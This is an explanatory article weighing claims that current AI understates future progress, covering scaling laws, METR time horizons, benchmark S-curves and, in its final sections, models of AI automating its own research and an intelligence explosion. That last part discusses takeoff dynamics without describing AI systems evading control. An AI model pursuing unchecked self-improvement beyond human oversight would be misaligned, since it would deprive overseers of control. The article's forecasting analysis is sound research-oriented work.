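# Do today's rapid AI gains understate what is coming? The arguments and the evidence since 2025

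## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write essays and computer programs. They reached a mass audience in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and have improved quickly since. Many researchers and developers conclude that the systems of 2025 were early and primitive, and that people who judge the technology by its present products will underestimate it. Critics accept the past gains but doubt that the pace will last, or that the technology will change much outside the laboratory.

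People make weak, middle and strong versions of this claim, often without saying which one they mean. The weak version is that later systems will be better than today's. The middle version is that if the present trend continues, AI will advance further than most people expect. The strong version is that the trend will steepen, so forecasts that extend the current trend will be too low. Someone can believe the weak version and expect only slightly better chatbots in 2030, so evidence that models keep improving does not show how far or how fast they will improve.

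### Where the wording comes from

The idea was already in a headline in 2023, when WIRED ran a column titled *You're Probably Underestimating AI Chatbots*. The best-known wording came a year later from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a Stanford seminar for aspiring entrepreneurs (full transcript in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI*, 2024). When the host, Ravi Belani, called ChatGPT phenomenal and asked whether the company's finances concerned him, Altman replied that ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best" and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again".

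He was defending a release policy when he said this. Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024) transcribes the passage, in which he goes straight on to argue that a company should ship imperfect products early so that people and institutions have time to adjust. He made a forecast elsewhere in the talk. The Decoder reported him as saying that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each be a lot smarter than the model before, and that "we are not near the top of this curve", but he gave no rate or date. Quartz reported that he had also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks", and there too his point was that present tools will look poor in hindsight.

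Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, turned the same thought into a rule for users. Stanford Seed (2024) gives the fourth of the four rules for working with AI in his book *Co-Intelligence* as "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." The rule is planning advice, not a prediction that progress will accelerate. Mollick complained to Stanford Seed that startups were building around the weaknesses of current models as if those weaknesses would last. In the book, Mollick (2024) says that progress "will likely slow", though from a pace that dwarfs that of any other major technology.

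By 2025 the slogan was company doctrine. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, repeated it in an interview for Lenny's Newsletter, *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*, and like Mollick concluded that people should build for abilities that are just emerging. According to the newsletter's summary, the gap between model releases had shrunk from between six and nine months to three or four. This does not by itself establish the strong version of the claim, because how often a company releases models doesn't measure how much better each one is.

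Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated the middle version clearly. In September 2025 he compared talk of an AI slowdown to the early weeks of COVID-19. He wrote that the scale of the pandemic was obvious then to anyone who extended the curve, but that most public commentators did not. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* summarises the post. Altman, Weil and Schrittwieser all worked for companies that sell these systems, and none of their slogans is evidence by itself. Taken literally, "the worst AI you will ever use" commits a speaker only to the weak version.

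### How developers make and improve a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Its developers start with pretraining, in which they feed the model large amounts of text and other data and train it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. People can easily underestimate what this simple task can produce. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher who joined Anthropic shortly after writing *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), says in that essay that he was wrong about it. Around 2021, it seemed obvious to him that next-token prediction could not give coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs.

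For years, developers improved models mainly by increasing training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Carlini puts the most expensive LLM training run of 2019, for OpenAI's GPT-2, at a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest runs five years later at a few tens of millions.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model tries tasks, and the developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. Carlini's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. To make it, DeepSeek gave an earlier model, V3, many hard problems. The training made V3 more likely to repeat whatever it had just done when it got an answer right, and less likely to do so when it got one wrong. Carlini compares this to the programs that learned the board game Go by playing against themselves.

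A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses on a question or task. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use each one as input for the next, so a hard problem gets thousands of tokens of work before the model answers. This addresses critics' earlier argument that a model could reason only a limited number of steps ahead because it does a fixed amount of work for each token.

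The last ingredient is the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a description of Codex, OpenAI's software engineering agent, as the model plus the harness. According to the same description, OpenAI trains the Codex models with the harness already in place, so the two are less separate than the definitions suggest. "Today's AI" is a loose term, because the same trained model can do noticeably more with better tools and more time.

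### How researchers measure progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known scoring, used to compare models. It is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. After that, scores can stay flat even if models keep improving. Carlini remarked in early 2025 that models were saturating benchmarks as fast as people could create them.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure with no built-in top score. Its researchers collect tasks and establish how long each one takes a skilled human. Models do very well on the short tasks and much worse on the long ones, so the researchers can pick a success rate, usually 50% or 80%, and find the task length at which a model achieves it. That length is the model's time horizon. A one-hour horizon at 50% means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour,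 regardless of how long the model itself runs.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, METR's David Rein says that over roughly five years an exponential function has fitted the growth of this measure very well. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period, and the usual way to state its speed is the doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. If a system starts with a horizon of H₀ and the doubling time is D months, its horizon after t months is

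H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

### One hour today, and two years on

Suppose a system can now handle one-hour tasks. If the doubling time is seven months, task length will double about 3.4 times in two years, to about 11 hours. If the doubling time is four months, it will double six times, to 64 hours, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work.

Most people do not think in doublings. Someone who watches the first year of the seven-month trend sees the horizon go from 1 hour to about 3.3, a gain of 2.3 hours. They would naturally guess that the second year will add another 2.3, for a total of about 5.6 hours.

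| Horizon after | The first year's gain, repeated | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 5.6 hours | 11 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 7.8 hours | 35 hours | 512 hours |

All three columns satisfy the weak version, since every figure is above one hour. The middle version concerns the gap between 5.6 and 11 hours. A forecaster who expects the same gain each year is too low by a factor of two after two years and by more than four after three, even though the doubling time has not changed. The strong version concerns the gap between 11 and 64 hours. A forecaster who correctly extends a seven-month doubling is still too low by a factor of six, because the doubling time has shortened. If it shortens only after the first year, the two-year figure is about 26 hours.

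Two confusions are common. Any exponential curve gets steeper on a linear scale, so a steepening curve is not evidence for the strong version of the claim, which requires the doubling time to shorten. Forecasters looking at the same models can also disagree about whether progress is accelerating because they use different baselines. One who fits only recent data and finds a four-month doubling time will see 64 hours as a continuation of the trend, while one who fits a longer history and finds a seven-month doubling time will call it acceleration.

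The choice of measure raises a similar problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares a plot of ECI scores, which is a shallow straight line, with a plot of time horizons, which shoots upwards. The post suggests that a horizon is roughly ten raised to a multiple of the model's total score on METR's tasks, so that equal steps in score multiply the horizon by equal factors. If hours of horizon were units of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, would be larger than all the progress in AI before it, which is absurd. So a straight ECI line and a constant doubling time for horizons can describe the same steady progress, and anyone who claims that progress is steepening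 has to specify the measure.

### What would prove each version wrong

The weak version would be refuted only if years passed without a new frontier model beating the old ones. Mollick thought that unlikely in 2024, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*, and few critics predict it. But the slogan can fail for an individual user even while frontier models improve. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI routed requests to different models depending on settings and payment. Mollick complained, in a comment that Willison reproduces, that a user who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got one of the worst AIs available.

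The middle version fails if growth flattens early. It also fails if most people already expect exponential growth, and its defenders tend to assume without checking that they don't. Carlini, who urges wide margins of error in both directions, illustrates the flattening with NASA's share of the US federal budget, which was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. An observer at that point could reasonably have predicted a base on the Moon. Within five more years the share had halved, and it never recovered.

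Sceptics often generalise such cases into the maxim that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise fast and then level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts the maxim but objects that it doesn't predict when the levelling off will happen. United Nations demographers, for example, repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. The essay argues that doubters should either model what drives the trend and when that will run out, or use the default for a process nobody understands, which is to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the AI trend is seven years old. Under the Pareto distribution that the essay assumes, such a trend has a 7/T chance of reaching a total age of T years, so the chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

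That number is fragile because it depends on the starting year and assumes near-total ignorance, when people do know something about chips, power and money. The essay itself also expresses doubt about what the distribution would mean for AI. A commenter under *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, a LessWrong post, fairly points out, against the other side, that a forecaster who draws a sigmoid has to say where growth ends, so others can find the mistake later, whereas an exponential forecast breaks down at an unspecified point. Attaching a level and a date to the middle version, such as 11 hours in two years, would answer both complaints and make it testable.

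A doubling time that stays constant or lengthens would refute the strong version. One argument for the strong version comes from how the time horizon is defined. METR's paper, as quoted in emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, says that an AI able to do every task human experts can do, at a given success rate, would have an infinite time horizon at that rate. A quantity that doubles at a constant pace never becomes infinite, so if such an AI ever arrives, the time horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. The logic is sound, but it depends on such an AI arriving and doesn't show when the faster growth would begin.

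The more common argument is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn do the same. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term whether capability explodes, progress only speeds up by some multiple, or the gains soon fade. Self-improvement could therefore begin without the strong version holding over any long period. In March 2025, Carlini proposed a test. He would become much more sceptical of continued exponential growth if a year or two passed without a paper or product that used one generation's outputs to train the next. He thought R1 had already come close to passing. But the test is easy to pass, because a loop of this kind can exist without making each round faster than the last.

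### Four positions in the dispute

Some people hold that today's systems are early and under-used. Mollick, in remarks published by NAB Amplify, says that even if work on the core models stopped now, there would still be another ten years of disruptive improvement. Others expect AI to speed up its own development, so that future progress is at least as fast as past progress. A third group thinks that current methods will run into limits of data, money or model design. A fourth accepts that the scores will keep rising but thinks that effects on real work and the economy will lag far behind.

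## The case that today's systems are early and under-used

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, published *The case for AGI by 2030*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means an AI system that matches people at most knowledge work. Todd argued that four things were improving AI at once: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning that taught models to reason, longer thinking time, and better scaffolds. He expected all four to keep working until 2028 and perhaps 2032. He thought most people had missed the recent progress because they didn't ask PhD-level science questions in daily life and still pictured language models as basic chatbots.

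### Four drivers

The current version of Todd's article, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, uses a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If developers use four times as much compute each year and new algorithms make that compute three times as effective, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Todd estimates that it grew by a factor of about 300,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At twelvefold a year, growth of that size takes about five years, so another such step after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would come around 2028.

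Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar count in *Situational Awareness* a year before Todd. He divided progress into compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", his word for removing handicaps that keep a model from using what it has already learned. He estimated that compute and algorithms together had multiplied effective compute by between 30,000 and a million from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He could not measure unhobbling on the same scale, but guessed that it had contributed about as much as either of the others.

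Readers can now check Aschenbrenner's list of handicaps. In 2024 he wrote that models had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly did not think before answering, and could only manage short exchanges. Later that year OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to its GPT-4o model and produced o1, which reasons at length before it answers. According to 80,000 Hours, o1 scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for people with PhDs in the field, on which GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. Progress on agents took longer. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make them work, but two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Memory is still a problem, and Todd lists models' inability to keep updating their weights (the numbers that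 training adjusts) among their biggest weaknesses. Still, developers made a lot of progress on most of Aschenbrenner's list within two years.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says all four of his drivers have kept working so far, though the details in his updated article are more mixed. Pretraining runs have grown more slowly, which he attributes to better returns elsewhere rather than a failure of the method. Reinforcement learning had enormous room to grow in early 2025, when DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million worth of computing on that stage of R1 and larger companies could afford a thousand times as much. By October 2026 it took up most training compute, so it can now grow only as fast as the total. Some of the rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 may therefore have come from a one-time catch-up in reinforcement learning compute.

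The four drivers are also partly linked. A laboratory can run out of good text for pretraining and still improve its scaffolds, but pretraining, reinforcement learning and long thinking all use the same chips, as do the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms. If chips became scarce, all four would slow together. Todd expects compute and research staff to become harder to expand around 2030, and the updated article says only that the drivers will continue "until at least 2028", dropping the earlier "perhaps until 2032".

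Todd argues that when one driver of AI progress gives out, researchers find another. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 just as pretraining seemed to falter, and he counts one new driver every year or two. It is reasonable to expect this to continue while the field attracts plenty of money and talent, but the pattern rests on very few cases.

### What a scaling law predicts

The expectation that larger training runs will keep producing better models is based on scaling laws, the measured relationships between the size of a training run and the model's prediction error. When a model reads a text, it gives each possible next token a probability. Its error, or loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have an error of zero.

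The best-known law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, which people usually call the Chinchilla paper after the model its authors trained:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the error that no amount of training can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to the limited amount of training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

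The formula lets a developer find the best way to split a training budget between model size and amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on only one or two. The rule minimises error for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model, so developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more text than this.

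The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication attempt by researchers at Epoch AI, found that the published formula did not match the data in the paper's own plots. The stated margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have required over 600,000 experiments, and the original team had probably run fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the constants enough to distort the predictions. The refitted formula kept the same form and agreed with the two other methods in the original paper. A later stress test, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also found the paper's advice on splitting a compute budget robust.

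*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results on C4, a large collection of web text. The rounded constants are E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488, and α = β = 0.353. These give a best ratio of 19.6 tokens per parameter, very close to the rule of thumb. For example, if a developer starts from a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and multiplies the compute by ten, the model and the data should each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, because α and β are equal. Each of the two reducible terms then shrinks by a factor of 3.16^0.353, which is 1.5.

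| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.155 | 2.02 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.97 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.94 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.92 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the error above the floor. The gain looks small in everyday terms. One such increase raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right token (the geometric mean) from 13.2% to 13.9%, and the next raises it by less. Believers in scaling rely on the regularity of these gains, because the formula has no point at which more compute stops helping.

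The bottom row is less trustworthy than the second. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well a formula of this kind, fitted to smaller runs, predicts the error of larger ones. The formula matched the smaller runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a factor of 300,000 by Todd's count, is far larger than any in the table.

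### How a smooth fall in error becomes a sudden rise in scores

A benchmark score is a percentage, so it cannot go below 0 or above 100, and in between it tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this to put many benchmarks on one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

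where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α says how sharply scores respond (it is unrelated to the α of the scaling law), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a model's capability rises in equal steps, and the first step takes its score on a task from 2% to 4%. The next six take it to roughly 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 58% and 73%. The first three steps add 12 percentage points and the last four add 59. Someone who checks at 2% and again at 4% will reasonably report that AI can't do the task, but at the same pace it will be able to do most of it two or three years later.

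Todd says he had not fully understood this when he made his early forecasts. On a log curve, he writes, a jump from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it like a jump from 10% to 12%. His comparison is roughly right at the low end of the S-curve. On the curve's underlying scale, going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, from 10% to 20% a step of 0.81, and from 10% to 12% only 0.20. Doublings are not similar in size higher up the curve, where going from 40% to 80% is a step of 1.79.

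Long tasks are a second reason AI agents can become useful suddenly. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes a twenty-step task in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes 82%. 80,000 Hours uses the example of booking a hotel, where the 90% agent is useless but the 99% agent is worth having.

The S-curve is a good reason not to read a low score as proof that a goal is distant, but it doesn't show when scores will start to rise quickly. Ho and colleagues note that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores sit on the flat part of the curve. A score of 2% is compatible with a benchmark that models will soon master and with one that will take them years.

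### Lower error and greater usefulness

The scaling law doesn't directly predict how useful a model will be. Thane Ruthenis raises this objection in *A Bear Case*, where he accepts scaling laws but points out that they describe perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In the worked case above, ten times the compute lowers perplexity from 7.6 to 7.2, as if the model were choosing among slightly fewer equally likely tokens. Ruthenis expects the next generations of models to bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps". He also invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

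Aschenbrenner calls it a misconception that scaling holds only for prediction error. He notes that OpenAI showed consistent improvement on coding problems across a millionfold range of compute when it averaged the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. Broader tests show similar improvement. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied questions that researchers picked because language models found them difficult, scores rose steadily as training compute grew a thousandfold.

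These replies show that lower error goes with higher test scores, which answers half of the objection. Even here, Aschenbrenner's remark that it is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph" should make readers a little wary, because a trend is easier to find when the analyst can choose the graph afterwards. The replies don't address Ruthenis's complaint about the tests themselves. Todd responds to that complaint by pointing to revenue. Spending on frontier AI has more than tripled each year since 2022, and he argues that companies would not pay if they got nothing for it. This is better evidence of usefulness than another benchmark would be, although companies may also buy a tool in the hope of gains they have not yet seen.

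### How much ability goes unused

The second half of the position is that people get less out of existing models than the models can already do. The most systematic attempt to put a number on this among the early studies came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, and asked how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. The calculation goes like this:

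1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge, and since GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, the gain was more than 20. In another case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to spot correct answers, picked the best. Together they outperformed a model that had taken 26 times as much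 compute to train. The extra training for these techniques usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run, but using them could take much more compute than running the original model alone. Writing 100 solutions and picking the best took about 200 times as much compute per answer.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other people's papers, whose authors had an incentive to choose benchmarks that made their techniques look good. A high figure can also mean that extra training compute does little for the benchmark. And many gains were narrow. OpenAI's method for training models to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 when human raters judged how well the model followed them, which was what OpenAI had trained it to do, but no gain on many other language benchmarks.

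METR's experience with GPT-4 avoids some of these problems, because the underlying model stayed the same. Aschenbrenner reports that the base model completed 5% of METR's agent tasks, and the version OpenAI had trained further for release completed 20%. Better training, tools and scaffolds later raised this to nearly 40%, about twice the score at release.

The other way to get more from a fixed model is to let it think for longer. OpenAI let o1 think for up to 100 times longer than usual, and its accuracy on coding problems kept rising. Writing for 80,000 Hours, Todd suggests that a customer could pay 100,000 times the normal price for an answer and get what would otherwise become available two years later. He bases this on a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI, which he describes as equating 100,000 times more thinking with 1,000 times more training compute. The Epoch passage he quotes gives a factor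 of about 100, and only in some cases. At twelvefold growth a year, a factor of 100 is worth just under two years and a factor of 1,000 nearly three, so his two-year figure fits the lower factor.

Laboratories now use AI thinking on this scale. OpenAI says its models produced over 100 billion tokens in reaching the solution it claimed in September 2026 to one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics. At the 300 tokens a minute that Todd assumes for human thought, a person working forty hours a week would need about 2,700 years to produce that many. The proof has not yet been formally validated, and it's unclear how much of the result came from the extra thinking and how much from a better model.

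### Whether these gains can repeat

Many of these improvements seem to be ones a developer can make only once. Davidson and colleagues say this about majority voting, in which a model solves a problem many times and submits its most common answer. The trick is obvious, and there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. They also suspect that combining several techniques on one task brings diminishing returns, so that two tenfold gains together yield less than a hundredfold gain.

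Developers have since built some of the techniques into the models. In 2023, telling a model to think step by step improved results on many benchmarks more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Reasoning models do this by default, so a user in 2026 cannot get that gain again by asking for it. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much these techniques could still improve a current model.

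Davidson and colleagues still expected more gains, because new techniques often improved on earlier ones and larger models tended to benefit more. For example, when researchers had people check each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, they got a further gain of about 8 over the earlier way of training a model to pick answers. Small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use their tools at all, which suggests that each new generation of models opens up techniques that did not work on the last. If this continues, researchers can keep finding new gains even if each one happens only once.

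Aschenbrenner thought that giving models more context would also make them more useful, with no increase in raw ability. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not read any of the company's documents. Mollick's claim of ten more years of disruption is plausible mainly because most organisations have barely begun to provide this context. But the gain then depends on how fast organisations change, so people who expect slow change can accept the whole argument.

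### Why the public sees less than the laboratories do

A frontier model exists for some time before the public can use it. Aschenbrenner notes that OpenAI says it finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, but it didn't release the model until March 2023. After pretraining, a developer still has to train the model to follow instructions and test it for dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers run those tests with the best available tools and scaffolds, and leave a safety margin for techniques nobody has invented yet. Careful developers will therefore sometimes hold back a working model or some of its abilities.

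Cost widens the gap between headline results and the products people use. A laboratory testing what its model can do needs to answer each hard question only once, so a 200-fold increase in running cost hardly matters. A company with millions of customers cannot spend that much on every answer. The public therefore gets a product tuned for price and speed, while the headline results come from the same model, or a newer one, using far more computation per answer.

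According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had claimed by October 2026 that its most powerful internal model could do the work of a human intern, and that its best internal model had solved over 100 open mathematical problems. Outsiders have trouble judging these claims because OpenAI chooses which results to publish and has an interest in impressing investors and customers.

The faster models improve, the more the delay misleads a daily user. Suppose the public is six months behind. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the internal model could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as the public one can. If it doubles every seven months, the factor would be 1.8. But a constant delay does not hide the rate of improvement, and a user who gives each new release the same hard tasks will see much the same trend six months late. Someone who only asks for help with emails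 will not see it, because models have been able to do that well for years.

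## The case that AI will speed up its own development

The strong version of the claim requires the doubling time to shorten, and the main reason to expect this is an argument the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at any intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, it could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes and disputes that conclusion. A machine might design a better successor and still find the next improvement much harder, or it might run short of something that intelligence can't supply, such as chips or data.

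Good's argument started from a machine that was already superior to everyone, but the modern argument starts from the automation of ordinary research work. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that once AI systems do all the work of AI research, progress could keep accelerating through better software alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that software matters most because a laboratory can put a better model to work on its own research almost at once, while better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

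Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. These companies now employ thousands. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year, from tenfold growth in effective training compute and 2.5-fold growth in inference compute, compared with 4% a year for human researchers. Both estimates cover only the thinking part of research. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and most of the disagreement is about this need.

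### The milestones of AI 2027

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its first milestone is a superhuman coder that takes over the programming in AI research. The second is a superhuman AI researcher that also takes over the rest of the work, including choosing what to try. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The last two milestones are an AI researcher far better than any human and then superintelligence in every field. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes the predicted takeoff as taking just a few years.

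A forecaster can estimate the time between two milestones by dividing the time human researchers would need without AI help by the speed-up that AI provides. If people alone would need five years to get from the coder to the researcher, and AI makes research go five times as fast, the step takes one year. If the speed-up grows along the way, the step takes less time, so even a very hard last step can take only months.

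Estimating the date of the first milestone needs a different method. In later work the group uses a similar milestone, the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They measure progress towards it by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, the date would be early 2030.

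The evidence for the doubling time is mostly surveys of Anthropic's own staff, who probably overestimate their gains. Lifland and colleagues reply that this bias would distort the trend only if it had been growing. That is fair, but the bias could have grown as staff became more enthusiastic about a new tool. Coding trends also don't show how soon an AI that is excellent at programming will become excellent at research.

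### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Better AI researchers make progress faster, but each further gain is harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a formula from the economist Charles Jones to combine the two effects:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, and the left side is its growth rate. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and if it is below 1, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work.

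The return to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With human researchers, a low r just means that a company must keep hiring. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so E grows in step with A. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, whereas if r is below 1, each takes longer.

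Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each new doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. With r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times the effort and takes about 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.8, it needs 2.38 times the effort and takes about 1.19 times as long.

| r | Fifth doubling takes | Five doublings (32×) take | Seventeen doublings (about 130,000×) take |
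|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 24 months | 3.9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months | 8.5 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 44 months | 48 years |

Over the first five doublings, the rows differ by less than a factor of three, so an early observer would have trouble telling runaway growth from growth that will die out.

With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under 21 months, which is impossible because software must hit some limit, though it may be distant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an explosion starting from GPT-6 could cover a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, or nearly seventeen doublings. Davidson and Houlden's simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes the distance to that limit, along with r, the speed-up when AI first takes over the research,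 and the loss from parallel work. The loss from parallel work leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual. With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, for instance, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r for fully automated AI research, because no such research exists. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, whose results Epoch AI summarises, instead estimated r in fields with long records of software progress. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change improves its playing strength, and the researchers converted these gains into an equivalent amount of extra computing time. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% range of about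 0.5 to 1.1.

Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimates were above 1 in all four fields, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. Each rests on a single average growth rate and a count of people publishing papers. The same method gives about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole. Software research seems to have unusually high returns, but Epoch AI did not consider the results strong evidence that software alone could produce an explosion.

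Later estimates of r are higher. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

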